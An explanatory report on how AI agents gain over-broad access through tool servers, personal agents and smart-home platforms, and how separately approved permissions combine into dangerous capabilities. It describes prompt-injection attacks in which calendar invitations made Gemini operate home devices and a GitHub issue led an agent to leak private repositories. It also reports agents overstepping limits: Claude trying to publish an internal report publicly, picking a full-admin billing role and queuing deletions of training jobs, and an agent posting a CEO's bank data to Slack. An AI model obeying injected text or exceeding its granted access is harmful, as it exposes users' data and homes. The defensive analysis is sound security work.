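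A tool can also give an agent more access than its user has. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, often through MCP, and it may sign in to the system behind it with its own credential. Suppose Maya may see only her own region's invoices, but the invoice server's database account can read every region's. Unless the server checks which user a request is for, Maya's agent can retrieve all of them. An administrator who reviewed the agent's permissions would see only permission to call one tool. Surapani and colleagues cite research by Bühler and colleagues, who found that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to the computers that host them.

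The database can't easily catch this, because the requests come from the server's account. Its log shows a valid login by the server and may not mention Maya, the main agent or the sub-agent. Surapani and colleagues call it the attribution gap when a call has valid credentials but nobody can connect it to a task that a human authorised. They consider such calls more dangerous than calls with no credentials, because they look legitimate.

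Estimates of how many companies have this gap depend heavily on the wording of the question. Surapani and colleagues rely on an earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey, which Strata Identity, a seller of identity software, commissioned in September and October 2025. Strata Identity (2026) reports that only 28% of organisations in that survey could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. In the Aembit survey a few months later, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator, although only 25% agreed strongly. The requirement to trace actions in all environments is much stricter, which probably explains most of the difference.

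The Aembit survey's best-known result is that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell agents' actions from people's, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). In Baron's full report, 32% could do so "very clearly", and the 68% are all the rest, so some of them may be able to tell the two apart reasonably well.

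### Personal agents that arrive already logged in

Maya's company chose to install its agent, but employees also connect personal agents to their work accounts, often without involving IT. Most Microsoft 365 setups let employees approve these connections themselves, according to *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026).

Heaton recounts how Shane Mac, a software company's chief executive, set up a personal "CFO" agent to report on his bank accounts each month. Mac gave it read-only access to the accounts and told it to report only to him, in a group chat named "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses in a company Slack channel called "Exec-team".

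*Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that an agent posted bank data belonging to a CEO, Mac, to his work Slack, which he had connected to a different agent. Mac's agents, which were part of xAI's Grok Bot, ran on one cloud computer and shared all their connections, much as programs share a service account. Read-only access prevented the agent from moving his money, but it did not limit where the agent could post what it read. Mac disconnected everything afterwards, including Google, his calendars and his payments.

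Here, private information reached a workplace. Company information can also leave the workplace through personal agents, which have spread quickly enough to make this likely. Lorica (2026), in *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work*, cites workplace monitoring by the security company Jazz, which found that Muse touched corporate data at 6% of companies on its launch day and at 39% within six weeks. Dots reached 18% in two weeks. The companies Jazz monitors may not be typical, and the figures don't measure how many employees at each one used an agent or how much data it handled.

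How an agent gets access affects what the employer can see. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) lists several routes. If the employee approves an OAuth request, an administrator can at least find the grant in the company's settings. If the agent signs in through a browser with a saved password, the login looks like the employee's own. An agent on the employee's laptop may read whatever the employee allows it to. Muse's Mac app, for instance, can read files, notes, calendars and email with permission, and the user can also give it full disk access.

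An employee can also paste in an API key, a long-lived credential for programs. This creates no OAuth grant, so controls that watch only for grants will miss it, as Columbus (2026) points out in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility into what*. The employer would have to check the records of who created keys or the logs of the service that accepts them.

Meta designed Muse so that the agent never holds the real credentials. They sit in a separate store, and another process inserts them as a request leaves for the outside service. This makes them harder to steal through the agent, but it doesn't reduce what the agent can do with them. Muse also gives its user a record of what it has done and plans to do. Columbus of VentureBeat found no equivalent for the employer in Meta's launch documents or the consumer product. When VentureBeat connected Muse to a live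 Google spreadsheet, the agent added a row in nine seconds. The test used a personal account, so it doesn't show whether a company's controls would have detected or blocked the change.

Other programs can inherit access from the agent. In September 2026 the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app that let malware already running on the computer capture the token used to control the agent. The malware needed no special permissions on the Mac, yet Wardle showed that a hijacked session could obtain the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day by removing the setting responsible. The flaw did not give access to the separate credential store in Meta's cloud.

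Some personal agents are becoming easier for an employer to identify. The Hacker News reports that "specialist" versions of OpenAI's Dots will have their own identities and credentials, and that OpenAI is working with Microsoft to let companies manage them. This will help only with the agents a company knows about. The rest, which Surapani and colleagues call "shadow agents", are unregistered, so a service may see only a generic key, and nobody can work out whose agent used it. The researchers warn that burdensome approval procedures encourage people to set up agents in secret, and recommend making registration easier than avoiding it.

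## What have smart homes shown about access that spreads?

Smart homes had problems with over-privilege about ten years before AI assistants did. A smart home platform links devices such as locks, lamps and smoke alarms, and runs small apps that control them. The early apps were much simpler than AI assistants. They followed fixed instructions, so an email could not mislead them. Many still got far more access than they needed because of how the platforms granted it.

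### A battery monitor that could unlock the door

In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016), Fernandes, Jung and Prakash studied SmartThings, a Samsung-owned platform with more apps than any competitor. They downloaded the source code of 499 of its 521 apps and wrote a program that compared what each app could do with what its code did.

SmartThings grouped a device's functions into "capabilities". The lock capability covered locking the door, unlocking it and checking whether it was locked. An app that locks the door automatically never needs to unlock it, but its developer had to request the whole capability. At least 276 apps, or 55%, gained access this way to commands or readings they never used. Fernandes and colleagues point out that the commands in a capability can carry very different risks, since turning an oven off by mistake may ruin a meal but turning it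 on by mistake can start a fire.

The installation process gave apps more access. SmartThings had the user choose from a list of compatible devices, without showing which capabilities the app had requested, and then gave the app everything the chosen devices could do. A battery monitor, for example, requested only the ability to read battery levels. If the user included the front-door lock, which runs on batteries, the app could also open the door and set new entry codes. At least 213 apps, just under 43%, received whole capabilities that they had not requested or did not use.

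Both figures are conservative. The researchers counted doubtful cases as properly limited, and assumed that users had connected each app to the compatible devices with the fewest capabilities. They compared their results with an earlier study of Android, which found a third of 940 apps over-privileged and attributed much of this to developers' confusion. On SmartThings, by contrast, even a careful developer could not have prevented the battery monitor from gaining control of the lock.

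Users didn't expect this either. The researchers showed 22 SmartThings owners the installation screens for a battery monitor, and 20 said they would let it monitor the door lock. Only three thought it could send their door codes to an outside server, although the researchers had built a battery monitor that texted such codes out. The survey was small and asked about an imaginary installation. But the participants were enthusiasts, with 15 apps each on average, and most other users probably knew less.

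Some developers had come to rely on the excess access. The code in 68 apps used functions the apps had never requested. One app woke people by slowly brightening their lights, and also changed the colour if the lights allowed it. Another played music when someone came home, and used its unrequested access to switch the speaker on. Requesting that function properly would have shown the user two identical device lists, so the shortcut made installation simpler. It also made the problem harder to fix, because narrowing the apps' access would have broken features that people used.

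SmartThings told the researchers in January 2016 that it would strengthen its OAuth tokens by April and consider the other problems in future releases. In 2022 the company retired the technology behind these apps, so the 2016 percentages describe a system that no longer exists. Samsung's *The New Era of Edge and Matter* (2022) announced that the apps would be removed from 30 September, and SmartThings later gave 31 December as the shutdown date.

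Its replacement instead has separate scopes for reading devices, for renaming or deleting them, and for sending them commands, according to SmartThings' *API Access App Setup*. An app can hold each scope for particular devices or for all of them.

| App | What it needs | What SmartThings gave it in 2016 | What the current scopes would give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery monitor | The lock's battery level | Every function of the lock | Everything the lock reports |
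| Automatic lock | The command to lock | Every function of the lock | Every command the lock accepts |

It is an improvement that a battery monitor no longer has to be given the power to open the door, but an automatic lock still has to be given that power because every listed device scope covers at least a whole device.

SmartThings has also shortened the life of its personal access tokens, which now expire after 24 hours, according to its *Authorization and Permissions*. Users could set tokens created before 30 December 2024 to last up to 50 years, so some may still work long after a house has new owners.

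### Rules that needed less than their tokens allowed

IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", lets people connect services with rules such as "if the smoke alarm goes off, turn off the oven". To run this rule, IFTTT needs a token for the alarm's service and another for the oven's. It keeps such tokens for all its users, who numbered about 11 million by 2018.

*Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2017) tested what the tokens allowed. It first examined the consent screens of 128 services. Of these services, 101 described the requested access well or acceptably, but 122 made the user accept everything or nothing, so even a user who understood the request couldn't narrow it.

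They then tested 24 services in depth and found that 18 of them, or 75%, gave IFTTT access to operations it did not need. That percentage covers only the 24 services tested, though it is sometimes applied to all 297 that IFTTT supported at the time. The researchers could measure only 69 of the 297 from outside, and they picked 24 that accounted for about 80% of the rules involving those 69. Sixteen of the 24 controlled physical devices, and ten of those gave IFTTT more access than it needed.

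Google Drive is an example of how the excess built up. A user might have only one rule, which adds a row to a spreadsheet whenever the front door opens.

| Level | What it allows in Google Drive |
|---|---|
| The user's rule | Adding a row to a spreadsheet |
| IFTTT's menu of actions | Adding a row, uploading a file, creating a document or adding to one |
| IFTTT's token | All of these and more, including deleting files |

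IFTTT had left deletion off its menu because users might lose files, but its token still allowed it, so a thief with the token could delete a user's files. The researchers also report in *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2018) that IFTTT's tokens could turn off video surveillance in homes that used the MyFox security system. They were describing what would happen if someone broke into IFTTT, and report no such break-in. The later thefts from Drift and Klue showed that the danger to a central store of tokens was real.

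They proposed limiting each token to one rule. In the smoke alarm example, the user approves the alarm's service and the oven's service once each, through a small program on their own phone. The program obtains a token that can only turn off the oven in response to that alarm, and passes it to the platform's cloud. When the alarm sounds, its service issues a signed and dated message. The cloud must send both the token and the message to the oven's service, which refuses the command if the message is missing, too old or altered. An intruder who controlled the cloud could turn the oven off after a real alarm, but could not turn it on.

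In tests, this added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule and reduced the number of rules the system could process by 2.5%. Adoption is a bigger obstacle than speed, because each online service would have to check the new tokens. The researchers wrote software that lets a developer add the check with one line of code, but hundreds of companies would still have to add it.

A later system, minTAP, avoids some of this difficulty by working without changes to IFTTT. Chen, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Data Access Minimization in Trigger-Action Platforms*, observed that services sent IFTTT more data about each event than the user's rule required. For example, a rule that saves the subject lines of emails doesn't need the messages themselves. minTAP analyzes each rule to find which details the rule needs, and withholds the rest. It withheld a median of four sensitive details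 per rule when applied to real rules. It also blocks access to unrelated functions.

Neither idea had changed industry practice by 2023. That year, Ahmadpanah, Hedin and Sabelfeld wrote in *LazyTAP* that platforms such as IFTTT still required services to send excessive amounts of sensitive data. They also wrote that minTAP could not handle some of IFTTT's newer features, and proposed fetching each piece of data only when a rule needs it.

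All these repairs benefit from a rule that somebody wrote in advance. The rule states exactly what should happen, so a program can calculate the least access the rule needs. An AI assistant asked to "get the house ready for my parents" has no such rule, and may choose each step only after seeing the result of the previous one.

### How Matter shares a device

SmartThings and IFTTT made decisions about access in their own clouds. Matter, a common standard for smart-home products, puts those decisions in the devices. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry body, launched it in October 2022 with support from Amazon, Apple, Google and Samsung. A lamp that follows the standard can work with all four companies' home systems.

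*From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (Nino, Minning and Guan, 2026) explains the main terms. A controller, such as a hub, manages a group of devices called a fabric, and adding a device to the fabric is called commissioning. To commission a lock, the owner usually scans a code printed on it or in its manual. The controller uses the code to open a secure channel, checks a certificate showing that the lock is a genuine Matter product, and issues the lock a new certificate for this fabric. The lock and the controller then use their certificates to recognise each other.

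The lock doesn't check whether the controller is a certified product, so anyone can write their own controller. Matter therefore relies heavily on keeping the code away from the wrong people.

A device can belong to several fabrics at once. Someone could add the lock to Apple's home system and then share it with SmartThings because a family member has a Samsung phone. The lock keeps a list of what each controller may do, using four levels of privilege.

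| Privilege | What it allows | With a door lock |
|---|---|---|
| View | Reading information | Seeing whether the door is locked |
| Operate | Sending commands | Locking and unlocking the door |
| Manage | Changing the configuration | Adjusting the lock's settings |
| Administer | Full control, including the access list | Deciding which other controllers have access |

An entry in the list can also be limited to one group of functions, so Matter can let a battery monitor view the battery and nothing else. SmartThings could not do this in 2016. But Matter's four levels do not distinguish locking from unlocking, so an automatic lock would again get permission to do both.

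The larger risk comes from sharing. The controller that commissions a device becomes its administrator within that fabric, so a lock in two fabrics has two administrators, each with full control within its own fabric. If the family stops using SmartThings and removes the lock from its app, Apple's access continues, as it should. But a forgotten fabric can also keep its access for years, and someone looking at one company's app may not think to check another's.

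### Guests who kept their access

In *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning*, Fang, Liu and Xing (2026) looked for faults in how smart-home products handle owners and guests. Their tool, LL-Verifier, uses a language model to turn a written description of a product's rules into a formal model. A second program checks every sequence of events the formal model allows and reports any that would let a person take over a device remotely or operate it without permission.

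They applied the tool to 27 devices and found 35 flaws. Thirty of the flaws were new, and they reproduced all 30 on devices they owned. They assumed that the manufacturers' cloud services were secure and that nobody could intercept other people's messages. In many cases, the danger came from someone with a legitimate reason to be there, such as a holiday guest or a former employee.

One case involved a smart-home hub made by Aqara. Its owner can use Aqara's app to invite a guest with limited rights. The hub also supports Matter, and a guest could use Matter to pair the hub with their own controller, which the guest role should not have allowed. When the owner later removed the guest in the app, Aqara's cloud deleted the guest from its list, but the hub kept the Matter pairing in its own memory, so the former guest could still operate it.

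The owner had done what the app asked and had no obvious reason to suspect that any access remained. Fang and colleagues found the flaw by modelling Aqara's own pairing process, its guest system and Matter together. Someone who checked only the guest system would have seen the guest's access end on time. Products from Tuya, another smart-home company, had a similar flaw.

Revocation failed in another way on devices from eight makers, including Dyson, Huawei and Xiaomi. These devices accept commands both through the maker's cloud and directly from a phone on the same network. After the owner removed a guest, the cloud rejected the guest's commands, but the device still accepted the key that the guest's phone used for direct control. The former guest would have to be on the home network to use the key, which limits the danger, but one who lives in the flat next door might still know the Wi-Fi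 password.

The new flaws affected 23 vendors. According to Fang and colleagues, 14 of them and the Connectivity Standards Alliance have acknowledged the flaws and are releasing patches. The researchers name August, Philips and Tuya among the 14, but do not say how Aqara responded. Every vendor in the study had at least one flaw, but the researchers chose the products, so the result doesn't give a rate for the whole market.

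Matter has other weaknesses when a stranger can handle the devices. Nino and colleagues found that someone with temporary physical access to a home could keep monitoring and controlling its Matter devices after leaving.

### Faults that a patch can fix

Many smart-home failures are unrelated to integration creep. In February 2024 Wyze, which makes home cameras, told its customers that about 13,000 of them had received images from other people's cameras as the system recovered from an outage. Of these, 1,504 had tapped an image, which usually enlarged it and in some cases played a video. Wyze blamed another company's software, which had mixed up users and devices under heavy load, and added another check before showing videos.

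None of those customers had permission to see the images, and no connection that anyone had approved could explain how they saw them. Wyze's cloud had failed to enforce its existing permissions. This was an ordinary security failure in which one company's mistake reached thousands of homes at once. Even a household that had connected its camera to nothing else could have been affected.

A useful test is whether the access would remain if every product worked as its maker intended. In the Wyze case it would not, because customers would have seen only their own cameras. Nor would it remain with a Broadlink smart plug that Fang and colleagues tested, which gave guests the same key used to claim ownership. Broadlink can fix that mistake without asking anyone to give up a connection.

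The SmartThings battery monitor is the opposite case, because it gained control of the lock on a platform that was working as designed. A single approval left it over-privileged. The Aqara case is between a fault and creep. The owner wanted both a guest system and Matter, and each was useful, but the company hadn't ensured that removing someone from one would remove them from the other. The company can presumably fix this with an update, but an update can't settle what an assistant should be allowed to do with connections that all work correctly.

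### What an AI assistant gains from a home platform

IFTTT now lets AI assistants use the services its users have connected. *What is IFTTT MCP?* (IFTTT, 2026) describes existing users' connected services as "immediately available to your AI assistant" once they set up the link. According to IFTTT, the assistant can use any service connected to the account, out of more than 1,000 it supports, and a user can link several assistants at once. Microsoft's *IFTTT MCP Server Streamable (Preview)* describes a similar link for Copilot, which can control smart-home devices from a chat.

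Suppose someone connected a garage door to IFTTT in 2019 for a rule that closed it every night. In 2026 they link ChatGPT to IFTTT to get help with a spreadsheet. ChatGPT also gets access to the garage door, with whatever actions IFTTT offers for it. The owner approved the connection for one fixed rule, but that approval now also covers a program that chooses its own actions.

The user's subscription also affects what the assistant can do. On IFTTT's free plan, an assistant can search for services and set up rules. Pro lets it run actions directly, and Pro+ also lets it query data. Someone who upgrades to get more rules may give an assistant new powers without thinking about it. The assistant can still do only what IFTTT offers, because it acts through IFTTT and never holds the token for the garage door.

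Home Assistant, an open-source home platform usually run on the owner's hardware, has more detailed controls, but its defaults allow broad access. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, an owner can link an AI app such as ChatGPT or Claude and choose which sets of tools it gets. The "Device control" set lets the app reach only the devices that the owner has made available to voice assistants. The "Home Assistant" set lets it read every device's state, history and logs, and perform any action in the system.

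In a new installation, the main link gives the AI app every set of tools, including any that the owner's other integrations add later. The link requires an administrator's account, and its read-only setting is off by default. If the owner has blocked voice assistants from accessing the front door, that restriction applies only to the "Device control" set, so the AI app can still access the door through the other set.

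The default for later tools is a rare case of a company making integration creep a setting. The owner agrees once, and the AI app's permissions then grow whenever somebody installs an integration that brings new tools. Home Assistant lets the owner turn this off, select individual sets of tools or make the main link read-only. It also left older installations unchanged so that the owner's existing selection would not widen by itself. Claude asks before it uses one of these tools, unless the user has told it always to allow that tool.

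A read-only link stops an assistant from unlocking the door, but it doesn't protect the household's privacy. Months of records from locks, lights and motion sensors can show when people sleep, when they go out and which room they use. An assistant that also handles email could pass this information on, as Shane Mac's agent did with his bank balance.

Households may not have to link their devices again to use them with Amazon's Alexa+ or Google's Gemini for Home. These assistants replace older ones on speakers and displays that people already use to control their homes, and the linked devices stay connected. A language model can now control a lock or heater that someone set up for an assistant that recognised a limited range of commands. Researchers have already used text in a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini operate devices in a home.

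Platforms can also connect to one another, which lengthens the chain between an assistant and a device. Home Assistant's *SmartThings* explains how to bring SmartThings devices into Home Assistant, including locks, with commands to lock and unlock them. A household could build the following chain over a few years:

1. Someone adds the front-door lock to SmartThings, to check from work that the door is locked.
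2. Someone connects SmartThings to Home Assistant, to see all the household's devices on one screen.
3. Someone links ChatGPT to Home Assistant with the default settings, to ask why the heating bill is so high.

ChatGPT can now unlock the front door through Home Assistant, which has access to SmartThings. The SmartThings list of connected applications would show Home Assistant but not ChatGPT, so a person who checks it for AI assistants would find none. On each platform, an automation rule can also set off another rule that the first rule's author never considered.

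Some links in this chain are narrower than they used to be. Home Assistant needs a SmartThings personal token only during setup, and that token expires within a day. The connection it creates continues, however. To remove it, the owner has to delete the integration in Home Assistant and then delete the Home Assistant application in SmartThings. Neither step removes ChatGPT's link to Home Assistant, which would still reach every other device in the house.

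## How do separately approved permissions combine into a new capability?

ChatGPT's control of the front door lock depends on three approvals, none of which gives a language model that control by itself. The household could end it by withdrawing any one of the three.

### Counting the routes

Suppose an agent can both read from and write to several services. What it reads in one service can affect what it does in another, so there is a possible route from each service to every other. With n services, that makes n(n − 1) routes. The two directions between a pair of services count separately because they create different risks. If the agent has access to an inbox and a door lock, a stranger's message could lead it to open the door, and it could also email out the lock's record of when the family comes home.

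| Connected services | Possible routes | Routes added by the latest connection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 8 |
| 10 | 90 | 18 |
| 20 | 380 | 38 |

Going from five connected services to ten doubles the number of approvals but raises the number of routes between services from 20 to 90. The tenth approval alone adds 18 routes, one in each direction between the new service and each of the nine already connected, although the consent screen describes only the new service. If five of the ten services are read-only, the total falls to 45, because a route can end only at a service the assistant can write to.

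These numbers are counts of possible routes, not estimates of likely harm. A route from the weather forecast to the shopping list counts the same as one from the inbox to the lock. The agent may never use most of the routes, and some are the reason for connecting the services, such as the one that turns a plumber's email into a calendar entry.

The count also misses any danger that requires several capabilities at once. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together if some result requires two capabilities at once. When every result requires only one capability, the combined agents can reach only what one or the other could already reach, so combining safe agents is safe. But an agent that can only read private files cannot leak them, and neither can an agent that can only send messages, while an agent with both abilities can. Checking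 each component separately therefore cannot guarantee that the whole system is safe.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often such combinations occur among skills, bundles of instructions and scripts that people download to give an agent new abilities. They collected 1,520 skills from the public registry ClawHub and drew up ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the internet. More than half, 869, contained a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed, but an automated scan flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs among them.

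The scan was deliberately over-sensitive and was triggered by words in a skill's description as well as by its code. The researchers checked a sample of 200 hits by hand and estimated that about 18% of all hits were real risks. From this they project that around 4% of the pairs, or some 8,600, would be risky to install together. The projection assumes that when a pair matches several forbidden combinations, the matches are either all real or all false, and that the agent can use all its skills in one session with nothing separating them. Still, checking one skill at a time would miss all of these pairs, because each skill had passed on its own.

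### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known dangerous combination is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving an agent all three, because a stranger can then write instructions into something the agent will read, and the agent may follow them and send the stranger private data. This works because a model receives everything as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from anyone else's.

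A single approval can grant more than one of the three properties. An email account that an agent can read and send from has all three, since it holds private messages, receives messages from strangers and can send new ones. Web browsing often adds two, because a page can contain hostile text and a request to a website can carry data to whoever runs it. A person who has connected only a folder of work documents may therefore complete the trifecta by turning on browsing.

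Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out of the product. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ChatGPT users in June 2026, applies the same idea more broadly by limiting outgoing requests. Willison welcomed it because the limits do not depend on a model's judgement. But a vendor can block these routes only in its own product, while MCP encourages users to combine tools from many sources. Developers can weigh the danger when they enable a tool, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), but non-technical users may not realise that enabling one gives an attacker more to exploit.

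Tools that can be combined to leak private data are easy to find. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers and judged that 1,062 of the tools (8.7%) could serve in such a chain. At least one of these tools appeared on 27% of the servers. The researchers assumed that every server was honest and secure, so these are legitimate tools that an attacker could misuse in combination.

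Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the trifecta into a rule for developers. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally.

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Theft of private data | Theft, and harmful actions of other kinds |
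| What the agent can reach | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| What the agent can do | Communicate outward | Communicate outward or change something |
| Unit | The set of tools an agent has | One session |
| If a task needs all three | Avoid the combination | Have a person approve, or use another reliable check |

Meta's wider wording matters in the household example because it covers a stranger's message that gets the assistant to unlock the door. The lock is a sensitive system, and unlocking it changes its state. The trifecta covers only data theft, so it doesn't include this attack.

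Meta's rule is also easier to work with because the developer can choose which property to give up. In Meta's example, an assistant that manages an inbox could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or send mail to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change which properties it has partway through a session, for instance by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

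However, the rule depends on how developers classify the systems involved. A developer who doesn't consider a thermostat sensitive will count two properties instead of three, even though a burglar could use its data to learn when a house is empty. Meta also acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without thinking, and that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes.

### A calendar invitation that operated a home

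*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, August 2025) showed that combining calendar and smart-home access in Google's Gemini assistant, a product people already used, let a calendar invitation control devices in a home. Gemini has a central model that plans a task and passes parts of it to specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for Google Home. The researchers sent calendar invitations containing hostile text to their own accounts. When the user later asked Gemini about upcoming events, the calendar agent fetched the invitation and the text entered the conversation. Gemini then acted on it, opening windows, starting a boiler and switching lights on and off.

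An attacker would have needed only the victim's email address. The researchers also used emails and shared documents, and described 14 scenarios in five classes.

| Class of threat | What the hostile text affects | Scenarios | Rated high or above | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Gemini's replies in the current session | 3 | 2 | Steering the user to a fraudulent site |
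| Long-term memory poisoning | What Gemini remembers between sessions | 1 | 0 | Persistent disinformation |
| Tool misuse | Tools of the agent that read the text | 1 | 0 | Deleting calendar events |
| Automatic agent invocation | Tools of a different agent | 3 | 3 | Opening the windows |
| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on the phone | 6 | 5 | Streaming video of the user |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, although they individually rated ten of the 14 (71%) in that range. The ratings combine their judgements of how much damage an attack would do and how easy it would be, so they do not measure how often such attacks happen.

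The researchers generally rated threats higher when they crossed from one agent or app to another. In nine scenarios, the hostile text led Gemini to use a different agent or app from the one that had read it, and the researchers rated eight of those high or above, including all four critical threats. They rated two of the other five scenarios that high. Strangers could control windows through text in the calendar only because one assistant had access to both the calendar and Google Home.

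The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare fixes. By June it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of hostile instructions. According to Google's fuller statement, which Nassi and colleagues published on the study's website, the confirmations cover device control and actions that cross from one application to another, so they directly address the combination of permissions. Google also tested the fixes by rerunning the original attacks with many variations.

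Nassi and colleagues then estimated the risk that would remain if an assistant had a set of defences they recommend, such as isolating agents from one another and limiting each request to one agent. No threat stayed above medium risk, with six rated medium, four low and four very low. These ratings are a forecast for the recommended defences, not a test of the ones Google installed.

The forecast is also sensitive to small changes. The researchers scored the ease of an attack from 0 to 3 on six factors, including the equipment and expertise it requires, and took the average. With the defences in place, the scores were 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2. They average 1.17, which counts as unlikely because it is below 1.2. One more point would raise the average to 1.33, which counts as moderately likely, and all six medium threats would become high again. An attack would score that extra point if it needed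 only one specialised server instead of a cluster of specialised processors.

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed another flaw involving calendar invitations. Text in an invitation could lead Gemini to reveal private meeting data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). Google has fixed that flaw too, according to OECD's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposes Private Calendar Data* (2026).

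### Public and private work behind one login

A dangerous combination can also arise inside a single service if one connection covers both public and private material. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this on test accounts the company created. The user had several private repositories and a public one, where anyone could post an issue. A stranger posted an issue containing hostile text. The user then asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to look through the public repository's open issues. The agent read the text, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read it. The published details included the names of private projects, the fictional user's salary and a plan to move abroad.

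Invariant Labs found no bug in GitHub's MCP server. The server let the agent read issues, read private repositories and propose changes, and the user's login permitted all three. Claude's desktop app asks for confirmation before each step by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant Labs sells tools for detecting these attacks, so it has a reason to stress them, but its demonstration is public and easy to follow.

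The company suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would prevent the combination while leaving each permission in place, but it would also stop an agent from copying a fix from one repository to another. A token limited to the one repository, as described earlier, would have had the same effect.

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning agents' tool calls for passwords and other secrets when a public repository is involved (GitHub, 2025). The scan is free and blocks one of the most damaging kinds of leak. But a scanner for credentials would probably miss a salary or a plan to move abroad, because both look like ordinary text.

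### Automation rules that set each other off

Combinations of this kind caused trouble before anyone connected a language model to a home. In *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (2019), Wang, Datta and colleagues studied how IFTTT rules affect one another. In one of their examples, one rule opens the windows if the temperature rises above 30°C, and another turns on the heater when someone gives a voice command. Each rule is harmless alone, but together they let anyone who can turn on the heater open the windows once the room is hot enough.

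These rules are connected through the air in the room, not through any setting on IFTTT. A list of every permission in the house would not show the connection, and the formula n(n − 1) would not include it. An AI assistant with permission only to run the heater would still have effective authority to open the windows.

Rules can also link through a shared service. The researchers describe one rule that phones the user whenever an appointment appears in the calendar, and another that adds an appointment whenever the user misses a call. One missed call starts a loop that keeps phoning the user and fills the calendar. This requires no attacker or misreading, since both rules work as written.

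To estimate how common such problems are, Wang, Datta and colleagues collected 315,393 published rules. About 65% of them had an action that could set off another rule through a shared service, and about 3% could do so through the surroundings, as the heater does. IFTTT keeps each user's set of rules private, so the researchers assembled plausible sets by favouring the most frequently installed rules. Of these sets, 66% had at least one potentially harmful interaction.

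That figure can make the problem look worse than it is. The most common problem was duplication, in which two rules perform the same action, and switching a lamp on twice does no harm. The researchers also assumed that an action would set off another rule whenever it could, because they could not see the conditions that users had added. Grouping the rules by author and ignoring duplicates gives a more informative result. Among people who had written at least ten rules, about one in five had rules that conflicted, looped or undid one another, assuming they ran all their own rules at once.

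### Is prompt injection the real fault?

In both the Gemini and GitHub cases, an agent followed a stranger's instructions. One could argue that this was the whole problem, and that an agent able to ignore such instructions could safely have broad access, just as a good human assistant may hold the house keys and read the post.

Recent results partly support this objection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting for the company's coding agent in which an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. An outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode. Without the check, an average of 0.09% succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% of attacks succeeded with a similar automatic review and 19% without it. If all agents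 matched the best of these results, attacks like the one on GitHub would become rare.

However, the evaluation used a fixed set of attacks that the evaluators had tuned against an older model, but attackers can study the current product. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that within weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. Someone deciding how much access to give an agent should therefore expect a determined attacker to get through sometimes.

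Permissions can also combine dangerously without an attacker. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company, none of which it attributes to prompt injection. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. In the third, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

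Claude's attempt to publish the report is the clearest case of a combination. It required access to an internal document and the ability to post publicly, and an engineer might reasonably want Claude to have both. Claude didn't need hostile text to prompt it, and apparently neither did Shane Mac's agent when it posted his bank balance to the wrong channel.

In the ClawHub study, having a dangerous combination of skills available did not make models more willing to misuse it, which limits the case against broad access. Wang and colleagues gave six models the same plainly harmful request while changing which skills were installed. The models agreed in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair of skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 17 of 18 with no skills. They could only answer in text, so the test measured willingness, not completed attacks.

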